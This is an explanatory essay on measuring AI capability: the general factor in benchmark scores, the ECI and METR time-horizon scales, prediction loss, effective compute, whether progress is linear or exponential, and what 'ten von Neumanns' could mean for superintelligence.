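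The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. MATH still correlated with GPQA Diamond at 0.59, and GSM8K with HumanEval at 0.53, which suggests that difficult reasoning and routine step-by-step work are partly separate skills. But the correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond was unstable, falling from 0.92 to 0.13 when Krakauer analysed the middle periods separately.

### Why the scores rise together

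Spearman's schoolboys were all at the school at the same time, whereas AI models come out one after another, and each company tries to make its next model better than its last. Newer models therefore score higher than older ones on nearly every benchmark, which makes the scores correlate even if the skills are otherwise unrelated.

We can estimate the size of this effect from Krakauer's figures. Release date accounts for 47% of the variance in GSM8K scores and 72% in GPQA Diamond scores. By the rule for multiplying loadings, date alone would make the two correlate at √0.47 × √0.72 = 0.58. If release date explained 60% of the variance in each of five benchmarks that shared no underlying ability, their scores would correlate at 0.6. Their first component would then account for 68% of the variance, which is more than *g* usually does in people.

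The trend does not fully explain the correlations, however. When Krakauer subtracted it from each benchmark, all the correlations stayed positive and the first component still captured 77% of the variance, down from 90%. Zhu made a similar adjustment, and the main factor's share of the variance that the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The uncertainty about that change was large, ranging from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. Both adjustments also remove some real progress, because part of the trend comes from newer models being better.

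Model size has a similar effect. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied 19 reasoning and language tasks on a public leaderboard of open models. One factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks had in common, and Kearns thought it was mostly a proxy for size. Removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. By the formula above, the first component would account for about 66% of the total variance at the higher average and 51% at the lower.

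Whether size counts as a confound depends on the question. Finding out whether two models of the same size differ in general ability requires controlling for size. But if making a network bigger improves nearly all its abilities, then size is a common cause of them, like the influences on a person's muscles in Scott Alexander's comparison. Researchers can also increase size deliberately, which nobody has managed to do with *g*.

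Kearns also found a problem with the scale of the scores. A rise from 98% to 99% halves a model's errors, while a rise from 50% to 51% barely changes them, yet both count as one point. When Kearns stretched the scale near its ends to correct for this, the same data gave three factors with 41%, 37% and 14% of the common variance, none of them dominant. But when Zhu applied a similar stretch to the newer leaderboard, the main factor's share rose. How dominant the general factor looks can therefore depend on how researchers scale the scores.

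Training data is another possible common cause. Krakauer notes that all these models are trained on overlapping collections of internet text. A model that has learned more from that text will do better on chemistry, history and programming questions, without having any general skill that would help it with something the text does not cover.

Companies also know the benchmarks and work to improve their scores on them. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations for tables like the one Google released with Gemini 3, which listed results on 19 benchmarks. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs all the scores, so a developer who improves it improves every score. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on each one separately because customers want them all. Both worlds would produce roughly the same scores.

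The difference between a deep and a contingent world matters for Chalmers's version of the intelligence explosion, in which one ability improves itself and other abilities improve as a result. In a deep world, a machine that made its successors better programmers would probably make them better at other things too. In a contingent world, their other abilities would improve only if people or the machine itself did the extra work and had the data for it. This might still lead to an explosion, but it would be slower.

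Finally, benchmark writers choose questions with current models in mind. Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, automatically rejected questions that models of the time could answer, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam — which its creators say is the toughest*. People stop using tests that every model passes, and Epoch AI suspects that tests on which the top models do badly get more attention. Nobody has a random sample of all mental tasks, so the correlations describe the tasks that people found worth testing in a given year.

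### What the general factor leaves out

Epoch AI also looked for a second component in the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 39 benchmarks into one number per model. The first component accounted for about half the variance, with positive weights on all the main benchmarks. The second was only borderline statistically significant. Its weights were positive for tasks in which a model operates a computer or plays a factory-building game, and negative for video, visual puzzles and very hard mathematics. The writer could not interpret this pattern until a colleague connected it to Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The five models that scored highest on the component were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

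"Claudiness" fits what people generally took to be Anthropic's priority, software agents that can carry out long tasks. The writer regards it as slight evidence for the contingent world, because the effort that made Claude good at this work did not make it exceptional at advanced mathematics. The evidence is slight because the statistics are borderline and many scores were missing. Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates from similar models, and models from the same family are often similar.

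Individual questions reveal differences that total scores can hide. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) analysed answers to selected questions from six older benchmarks and found separate factors for arithmetic problems, common sense about everyday procedures, and resistance to popular misconceptions. A model can be good at arithmetic and still repeat a myth common on the internet.

Vision may be the largest omission from these analyses. Krakauer's five main benchmarks are all text, and Zhu excluded the only benchmark with images from the main analysis because too few models had scores on it. A general factor derived from text alone cannot show whether a model that does well on text also does well on images.

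The best recent evidence on this comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark of 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. But when a group counted only if the model got every variant right on each of four tries, their average score fell to 86%. Mistakes in visual perception caused 73% of wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with images than with text.

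The 73% partly results from how Kelly and colleagues built the benchmark. They started from failures shared on social media and kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four attempts. If those models' most obvious failures were visual, visual questions were more likely to be kept. Even so, the result shows that a model can be very good at text and still make mistakes about pictures that a child would be unlikely to make. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people, also found consistent weaknesses.

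Vision could account for most of the errors without being a separate dimension. If the models that were best at text were also always the best at images, one number could still rank them. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models versions of three tests that psychologists use to study reasoning, memory and mental flexibility in people. The models' average results had a correlation of 0.86 with their average on 11 standard benchmarks. But for one of the tests, which uses pictures of abstract patterns, the correlation was only 0.09. Ten models are too few to settle the matter, but the results suggest that the standard benchmarks miss something about vision.

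### Ranking models, and ranking models with people

Within a single field, a higher-ranked model can solve nearly everything that a lower-ranked one solves. In *AutoformBench* (2026), nine models translated advanced mathematics into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Of the 341 tasks, 129 were solved by all nine models and 59 by none. In 30 of the 36 pairs of models, the one with the higher total solved at least 95% of the tasks that the other solved.

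The 129 tasks that every model solved inflate this figure. If the weaker model in a pair solved 180 tasks, the stronger one needed only 42 of the other 51 to have solved 95% of them. But in the median pair, the stronger model missed just two of the tasks that the weaker one solved. For these models and this kind of mathematics, "better" has a fairly clear meaning that does not depend on how anyone weights the tasks.

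The general factor supports a looser ranking of models across fields. If one current language model is far ahead of another on a mix of benchmarks, it will probably also be ahead on a new, similar benchmark. Small differences are less reliable because a different mix could reverse them. When models came out a year apart, their ranking largely reflects their release dates.

Including people can break even the loose ranking. Most people get nearly everything right on some abstract pattern puzzles but score near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. On GPQA Diamond, educated people working outside their own field score about 22%, slightly worse than guessing among four options. Experts score 81%, and the best model in late August 2026 scored about 95%. No single ranking of most people and these models can be right for both the puzzles and the science questions.

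A version of Epoch's index from that month therefore uses four axes instead of one: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks, and older question-and-answer tests. It also includes nine levels of human ability, from an average person to a committee of experts. The best models ranked above all nine levels in scientific knowledge but below most of them on abstract puzzles. The four axes were much better than a single axis at predicting scores left out of the calculation.

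The exact axes are less certain than the need for more than one. Only 6% of the combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score. Repeated calculations produced different axes without extra assumptions, such as that an expert is at least as good as an educated generalist at everything. Even with the assumptions, four out of ten runs placed the human levels differently, and in those runs the best models were still below the average person on puzzles. But the reversal between puzzles and science is visible in the scores themselves.

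People and machines can also find different parts of the same task difficult. In one test that Haznitrama and colleagues used, the player searches for tokens hidden in boxes and should not reopen a box without a reason. The 11 human volunteers had trouble remembering their moves, scoring 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see a record. The models always had the record but had trouble using it, and several scored close to zero on the harder version with images.

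The researchers also compared which versions of the tests were hardest for each model and for people. The difficulty rankings of two people typically correlated at 0.79. Gemini 3 Pro's rankings correlated with people's at 0.79 and GPT-5's at 0.72, but the correlations for the other eight models were near zero or negative. Those two were among the strongest models, so the mismatch might shrink as models improve, though two models are weak evidence of a trend.

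Newer results show that whether people or models score higher can vary even within vision. In *FlowBench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was more accurate than people in every category of spatial question about real photographs. It led by about 7 points on questions such as which object is closer, and by about 14 points on questions about distances in centimetres. On simulated images, people did better than every model without extra training for the task. The people and the models answered different sets of questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that splitting intelligence into "language" and "vision" would not be enough to rank people and machines consistently.

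The general factor also depends on which AI systems are in the sample. Nearly all the systems in these studies are language models with similar designs and training. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, could do nothing else. A sample with many such programs would have much weaker correlations, since the best program at one task would score zero on the rest. If AI systems redesign their successors, those successors may differ from today's language models as much as AlphaGo did, and today's correlations would then be weak evidence of whether their abilities would rise together.

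## Why the same AI progress can look linear or exponential

If one number ranks current language models fairly well, we can plot it against time to try to measure how fast AI is improving. Two well-known charts do this for many of the same models, but their trends have very different shapes. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the best models' scores have risen in a nearly straight line. On the time-horizon chart from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, the length of task that the best models can complete has doubled every few months.

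A made-up example shows how both can be right. Suppose a company releases five models at equal intervals, with time horizons of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 minutes. The first model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person one minute, the second at tasks that take four minutes, and so on.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon (minutes) | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
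| Base-2 logarithm of the horizon | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Success rate on 16-minute tasks | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |

The first row grows exponentially, and the second rises by equal steps. The third, which assumes the type of curve that METR uses, speeds up and then seems to stall. We could choose between the rows only if we knew what one unit of ability is.

### Elo ratings and playing strength

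Chess comes closest to having an answer. If player A has an Elo rating of *S*<sub>A</sub> and player B has a rating of *S*<sub>B</sub>, the formula for A's chance of winning is

*P* = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*S*<sub>B</sub> − *S*<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>)

(A draw counts as half a win.) Dividing *P* by 1 − *P* gives the odds that A wins, and most of the formula cancels:

odds = 10<sup>(*S*<sub>A</sub> − *S*<sub>B</sub>)/400</sup>

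A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of ten to one, 800 points means a hundred to one, and about 120 points means two to one.

If we give a player with Elo rating *S* a strength of 10<sup>*S*/400</sup>, the odds between two players are the ratio of their strengths. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) points out that strength has a true zero, which is a player who always loses, and that doubling a player's strength doubles their odds against every opponent. Strength is therefore a ratio scale, whereas only the differences between Elo ratings are meaningful. A program that gains 120 Elo points a year improves linearly in Elo but exponentially in strength, which doubles every year.

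It is less clear that doubling the odds of winning makes a player twice as good. The best chess programs never lose to people, but few would call them infinitely better at chess. Lewis suggests that they win so consistently largely because they never make a clear mistake, which is only one part of playing well. The odds also depend on how well the contest detects small differences. Suppose that Alice is 10% more productive than Bob. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will nearly always hire Alice, while one who can only detect differences of 50% will choose almost at random. Alice's odds of being hired differ greatly between the two employers, though her advantage over Bob is the same.

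We can apply the same method to any test by treating each question as an opponent. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 in mathematics and another gets 4, their odds of a correct answer are 3 to 2 and 2 to 3. The first pupil's score is 1.5 times the second's, but the ratio of their odds is 2.25. Neither figure measures how much better the first pupil is at mathematics.

### How the assumed curve sets the gaps in the ECI

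The ECI works much like Elo, with benchmarks as the opponents. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. Each model *m* has a capability *C<sub>m</sub>*, each benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D<sub>b</sub>* and a slope *α<sub>b</sub>*, and

score = *σ*(*α<sub>b</sub>* × (*C<sub>m</sub>* − *D<sub>b</sub>*))

where *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>) is the logistic curve, an S-shape that turns any number into a percentage. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is 1, a model one unit below the benchmark scores 27%, and models one, two and three units above it score 73%, 88% and 95%.

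A computer then finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the real scores. The original study used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they weren't run on all the same benchmarks. If the older model was run on an easy benchmark and a medium one, and the newer model on the medium one and a hard one, the medium benchmark links them.

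The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Percentage differences between models' capabilities are therefore meaningless. In the original units, GPT-5 scored 2.65 and the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81, so GPT-5 was 46% higher. Epoch AI now sets GPT-5 at 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, a difference of 15%.

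Epoch AI treats gaps between ECI scores as meaningful, saying that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But the sizes of the gaps depend on the curve assumed to relate capability to benchmark scores. On the logistic curve with a slope of 1, going from 27% to 50% and going from 88% to 95% are each one unit of capability. If scores instead rose in a straight line and stopped at 0% and 100%, the first gap would be about three times as big as the second. Lewis notes that when Ho and colleagues tried such a line, it fitted the scores about as well as the logistic curve. The choice of curve has little effect on the overall shape of the ECI chart, but it changes the distances between particular models.

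A different change alters the overall shape completely. If *c* = *e*<sup>*C*</sup> and *d* = *e*<sup>*D*</sup>, the formula becomes

score = *c*<sup>*α*</sup> / (*c*<sup>*α*</sup> + *d*<sup>*α*</sup>)

This version predicts exactly the same score for every model on every benchmark, so no benchmark score can be evidence for one version over the other. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 units of *C* a year, which is linear growth. In the new units, the same models improved by about 73% a year, which is exponential growth.

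### METR's time horizon

METR measures difficulty in human working time, whose units everybody understands. Until late 2026, its main task set had 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), skilled professionals make about four timed attempts at a typical task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For the 29% of tasks where too few people succeeded or the times were unusable, METR uses an expert's estimate instead.

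According to METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each AI model attempts every task six times. METR then fits a curve to the successes and failures. If *p* is the model's chance of success at a task that takes a person *t* minutes, then

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* × log<sub>2</sub>(*t*)

where *a* reflects how able the model is and *b* how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* is 50%. The left side is then zero, so log<sub>2</sub>(*t*) = *a*/*b*. For example, if *a* is 6 and *b* is 1, the horizon is 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 minutes. The same model would succeed at 29% of two-hour tasks and at 80% of tasks that take about 25 minutes.

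A two-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. The model itself is usually several times faster, and its chance of success varies between tasks of similar length. METR found that GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people whose times METR uses were also new to each task, like freelancers on their first day, so somebody who knew the project would often be much faster.

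These are the horizons of some well-known models, as Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, and The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* report them:

| Model | Date | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
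| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The last two intervals are wide because the test had few tasks long enough to challenge those models. Only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and METR calls any measurement above that length unreliable.

METR's first paper on the subject, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The pace was faster for models from 2024 onwards. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* puts the more recent doubling time at about three and a half months, or roughly a tenfold increase each year.

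METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, used longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that require judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful.

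The ECI and the time horizon mostly record the same improvement in different units. Ho and colleagues found that

time horizon in minutes = *e*<sup>3.69 × *C* − 4.58</sup>

fits the models on both scales well, with the index accounting for 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the horizon. GPT-4's capability of 1.60 gives a horizon of about 4 minutes, and GPT-5's 2.65 gives about 3 hours, both close to METR's own figures. By this formula, a steady gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by 7.6 each year, so it doubles about every four months. The straight line and the exponential curve are therefore compatible.

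However, multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data without assuming that it does. They found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI models, while outside that range difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of time. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their analysis also predicted more accurately than METR's which tasks models would solve. It does not use release dates, so they do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But a straight line on METR's logarithmic chart does not show that progress was equally difficult throughout.

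### Prediction loss

Companies that train language models have a measure, called loss or log-perplexity, that doesn't require any tasks. A model first learns by predicting the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in a huge amount of text. Its loss is the average of −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 0 would mean the model gave every correct token a probability of 100%. A loss of 0.69 means the geometric mean of those probabilities is about 50%.

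In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported OpenAI models' loss on the company's own code, which they had not seen in training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Once OpenAI had a model at about 0.76, it "started producing groundbreaking results" in mathematics. OpenAI expects further new abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) calculated from these figures that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to AI doing the research. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of the curve could be a measurement artefact.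 Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI had little unseen text to test on and may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens.

Loss falling seven times faster need not mean that ability is growing that much faster, because loss leaves out everything a model gains after this first stage of training. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss although they came out almost three years apart. Between them, OpenAI learned to train models to reason step by step, which greatly improves their results but does not lower their loss. Loss doesn't reflect those gains, so comparing how fast it fell during those years with how fast it fell afterward exaggerates how much AI as a whole sped up.

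The other difficulty is that nobody knows how low loss can go. Text is partly unpredictable even for a perfect predictor, so the lowest possible loss is above zero. If the minimum is 0.60, a fall from 0.99 to 0.91 removes 21% of the avoidable loss, while an equal fall from 0.76 to 0.68 removes 50%. If the minimum is 0.30, the same falls remove 12% and 17%. OpenAI expects smaller reductions in loss to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach the minimum, but it cannot say how much larger without knowing the minimum.

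Loss is also an average over every token, and most tokens are routine. A model that gets the one decisive step of a proof right might have almost the same loss as one that always gets it wrong. GPT-3.5's developers could not have predicted from its loss that a later model would produce new mathematics at a loss of 0.76.

### The logarithm of effective compute

Some forecasters instead measure what goes into a model, using effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a company trains a model with three times as much computing power as its last one, and its new algorithms need only a sixth of the computing power to reach the same result, effective compute has risen 18-fold. The factor of six is realistic, since Ho and colleagues estimate that the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold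 each year.

Effective compute has a true zero and meaningful multiples, but it measures an input. Lewis gives the example of a new model that needs only a tenth of the computing power to match an old one. If we gave the new model as much computing power as the old one, it would have ten times the effective compute, but we could not conclude that it would be ten times as capable.

One proposal is that ability grows in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, so every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same amount of ability. This agrees with the ECI, on which models' scores have risen roughly linearly while the resources used to develop them have grown exponentially. If the proposal is right, ability doubles at regular intervals only if the logarithm does. After one tenfold increase, the company would need to reach two in total, then four, then eight, by which point it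 would have a hundred million times the effective compute it started with. Exponential growth in ability would therefore require effective compute to grow much faster than exponentially.

But the proposal depends on how ability is measured. If ability means the time horizon, and the horizon grows 7.6-fold in a year while effective compute grows 18-fold, then ability is roughly proportional to effective compute to the power of 0.7. It would still grow more slowly than effective compute, but it would grow exponentially. Even if ability is the logarithm of effective compute, "twice the ability" has no meaning, because the zero point depends on the unit of compute. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations has a logarithm of 26, but if we count in trillions of operations, the logarithm is 14.

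### The essay against any vertical axis

Lewis argues in a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum essay that no chart of AI capability has a good vertical axis, which would need at least an interval scale. In Lewis's view, researchers have to connect a measurement to the thing it measures, and that thing to what they care about. If these connections are loose, researchers can say that one model is better than another but not how much better.

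Lewis thinks AI progress is hard to measure in the same way that skill at football is. Runners are easy to compare by speed, so we can say that someone who takes 20 seconds over 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional sprinter. Zinedine Zidane, one of the best footballers ever, did not run ten times faster or kick ten times harder than an ordinary professional, but if we count championships or earnings, the best players are ahead of the rest by orders of magnitude. Nobody can say which of these comparisons gives the true size of the gap.

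Lewis gives an example using METR's own figures. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes, a gain of 426. If ability is proportional to the horizon, this one upgrade was a bigger advance than everything from the invention of the computer to Opus 4.5. The figures are uncertain, but more accurate ones would not remove the problem, because a quantity that doubles every few months gains more in its latest doubling than in all earlier doublings combined. Measuring ability by the logarithm of the horizon gives a more believable result. Going from GPT-4's 4 minutes to Opus 4.5's 293 took about six doublings, and going from 293 to 719 took a little over one.

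The exponential may also come from people rather than from AI. Lewis suggests that the time a person needs grows exponentially as a task gets harder for that person. For example, a child might need a minute for a multiplication that an adult remembers in a second, and the adult might need weeks to answer a question that a doctoral student in mathematics could answer in an hour, though we would not usually call the student hundreds of times better at mathematics. METR has also found that its own engineers were about ten times faster than outside contractors at tasks from their own work, so a "two-hour task" takes two hours only for a particular kind of worker. If Lewis is right, equal steps in AI ability produce exponential growth in the time people need for the tasks AI can complete. The share of METR's tasks that models complete has risen roughly linearly, with every 6 percentage points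 corresponding to about one doubling of the horizon.

This does not make the logarithm the correct scale. Lewis allows that time may be what matters, in which case a pupil who improves steadily at school does so exponentially. But we would then have to accept that people differ in mathematical ability by many orders of magnitude, and that a machine could be a thousand times better than the average person and still be far worse than the best.

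### Benchmarks that follow the models

Lewis's most serious objection is that people choose benchmarks to suit current models. If the tests change along with the models, a rise in the score may partly reflect the change in the tests.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizon began rising 40% faster that October. Epoch AI links the speedup to the arrival of reasoning models. This looks like strong evidence that progress accelerated, because two different measures sped up in the same year.

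Another explanation, from Lewis, is that new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning arrived at about the same time as the new models, and they separate good models from slightly better ones more sharply than the older tests did. METR's tasks also change in kind as they get longer. The shortest quarter are mostly single steps, such as choosing the right file, while most of the rest are longer projects. Suppose that a project takes 50 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. A model that improves from 98% to 99% accuracy on each step gains only one point on single-step tasks, but the share of projects it completes rises from 36% to 61%. A model improving at a constant rate would therefore seem to speed up as it moved from single steps to projects.

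The statistical model behind the ECI should correct for this, because it estimates a separate slope for each benchmark. But this works only if every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve apart from its position and slope, which Lewis doubts. Without that assumption, the scores establish only the order of the models. This explanation predicts steeper slopes for newer benchmarks, and Lewis found that those released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average. But Lewis acknowledges that the same pattern could appear if the acceleration were real.

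Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the acceleration on three of four measures. The exception was WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI thinks this may be because WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not trained their models for. Lewis's explanation also fits, because WeirdML is a single benchmark and does not mix old tests with new ones, so this exception alone cannot show which explanation is right.

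### What the measures are still good for

A sudden change of pace is harder to dismiss than the shape of a curve. Suppose a model's horizon doubles every eight months until it reaches 60 minutes, and every four months after that. At the change, the pace goes from 1/8 of a doubling a month to 1/4 on a logarithmic scale, and from 5.2 minutes a month to 10.4 on a scale of minutes. It doubles on both scales, and it would on any other smooth rescaling, because rescaling multiplies the pace just before and just after the change by the same factor. People who disagree about whether AI progress is linear or exponential can therefore still agree that it suddenly became twice as fast.

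A gradual acceleration does not have this advantage, since a smooth rescaling can create or remove one. The argument also doesn't help if the test changes at the same moment, as Lewis suspects happened in 2024. Researchers can avoid that problem by keeping the tasks fixed through the period they study, as long as the tasks are neither too easy nor too hard for the models. Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data and could reliably detect a twofold speed-up within two to three months. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR relied on a change of pace on the ECI in its study of Anthropic.

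Some units also matter in themselves. An employer pays for hours of work, so a machine that can do a two-day job may be worth about twice as much as one limited to one-day jobs, whatever this means for its intelligence. The exponential chart may therefore be the right one for judging how much human labour AI can replace. Lewis thinks economic measures are the least bad option for this reason, but warns that time horizons are only loosely related to them. While horizons grew from about one hour to about five, METR's studies of software developers found effects ranging from 20% slower work to 20% faster. Naam adds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real research tasks are messier than METR's, and that models' horizons on real research tasks have grown much more slowly.

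METR has also tried measuring AI in dollars. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes its "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI model and a human expert would achieve the same improvement. The model is the better buy only below that budget. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that each 1% gain in speed takes people about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. Six AI models with budgets of up to $10,000 had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. The human figure is very uncertain, but dollars are a clear unit, and the metric measures whether AI can improve AI more cheaply than people can, which an intelligence explosion would require.

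A trend measured in a perfect unit can still be unsafe to extrapolate. One reader of Lewis's essay praised revenue as a measure but said that, if its current trend continued, Anthropic's revenue would equal that of the rest of the world economy in about three years.

Forecasters often avoid the problem of the vertical axis by choosing a threshold, such as a time horizon of one month, and asking when the trend will reach it. The date is the same whether they plot the horizon or its logarithm, but they then have to defend the threshold. Lewis notes that METR seems to favour a month, while the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has considered thresholds from about 3 years to 125 years of human work. The longest is about 40 times the shortest, or just over five doublings. If horizons keep doubling every four months, models would cross that whole range in less than two years.

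## What "ten Von Neumanns" could mean: copies, speed and better thinking

A threshold of 125 years of human work could mean one person working for 125 years or 125 people working for one. The total is the same, but the results probably wouldn't be. "Ten Von Neumanns smarter than one" is ambiguous in a similar way, and has at least four readings:

- ten copies of von Neumann working together
- one von Neumann thinking ten times faster
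- one mind that gets as much done as ten von Neumanns
- one mind that solves problems no number of von Neumanns could solve

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* names extreme versions of three of these readings. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all. The remaining reading, productivity, is about results, which any of the three forms could achieve.

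*Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, compares the forms of superintelligence by how they would speed up finding a fact on the internet. Someone working at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time. Ten people searching at once find it only a bit sooner than one person would, unless their luck or skill varies a lot. The notes add that there is no obvious way to multiply the quality of a mind by ten.

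A fast mind can generally do whatever a comparable group can, because it can do each member's share in turn. But a group can't always match a fast mind. Suppose a project takes one person 100 days, with 80 days spent on steps that each depend on the one before and 20 on work that can be divided. Ten copies of that person would need 82 days, while one mind working ten times as fast would need 10.

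### Ten copies working together

If researchers could share out their work perfectly, ten of them would do ten times as much as one. In practice they duplicate each other's work, wait for each other's results and spend time explaining things. The parallel-work discount, λ, is an exponent that summarises these losses. If *N* equally able researchers work at the same time, then

output = *N*<sup>λ</sup> × output of one researcher

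When λ is 1 nothing is lost, and when λ is 0 the extra researchers add nothing.

| λ | Output of ten copies, compared with one | Copies needed to match one mind at ten times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 5.6 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 1.8 | 10,000 |

The phrase "as productive as ten von Neumanns" is ambiguous. It could mean as productive as ten von Neumanns working together, or ten times as productive as one. If λ is 0.5, which is only an illustrative value, ten working together do 3.2 times the work of one, and it would take a hundred to do ten times the work.

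The returns could also be worse than any row of the table. In the "fizzle" that Yudkowsky described, output grows only with the logarithm of the number of minds. If each tenfold increase in copies added as much work as one von Neumann does, a million von Neumanns would do seven times the work of one. With λ at 0.5, they would do a thousand times the work of one.

The history of science may not reveal the true value of λ. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 5*, one reader reported counting significant advances in four published lists and finding that the number per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists probably rose by about as much, so the total number of advances hardly changed, which would put λ close to zero. Another reader replied that the easy discoveries had gone. In this reader's own work on graphene (a sheet of carbon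 one atom thick), the first experiment was simple and each later one was much more complicated. If λ were zero, science could keep up its current pace with only as many scientists as it had in the 1700s, which the same reader doubted.

Crowding and harder problems both reduce the number of discoveries per scientist, so the totals alone aren't enough to distinguish their effects. Growth models therefore include a separate term for each.

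Even a good estimate of λ for people might not apply to AI. Yudkowsky thinks human science scales very badly with the number of scientists, but he mostly blames human institutions and the limits of human communication. Each new scientist needs many years of schooling, can pass on ideas only through speech and writing, and may have to wait for an older generation to retire before a new theory wins acceptance. A copy of an AI system starts with everything the original has learned. So λ could be higher for AI than for people, though copies that think alike may duplicate more of each other's work.

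Counting hardware instead of minds does not help, because it would count ten von Neumanns as ten average people. Von Neumann's brain was not visibly much larger than anyone else's. Yudkowsky crudely puts all human brains together at 10<sup>26</sup> operations a second, and by this measure humanity should be able to match seven billion von Neumanns in telepathic contact, which it plainly can't.

### Ten tries at one problem

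Copies can also work separately on the same problem, in the hope that one of them solves it. If each has a chance *p* of success and their results are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* copies succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If each copy independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40% with ten copies and 99.4% with a hundred. Adding copies doesn't help if each one has no chance of success.

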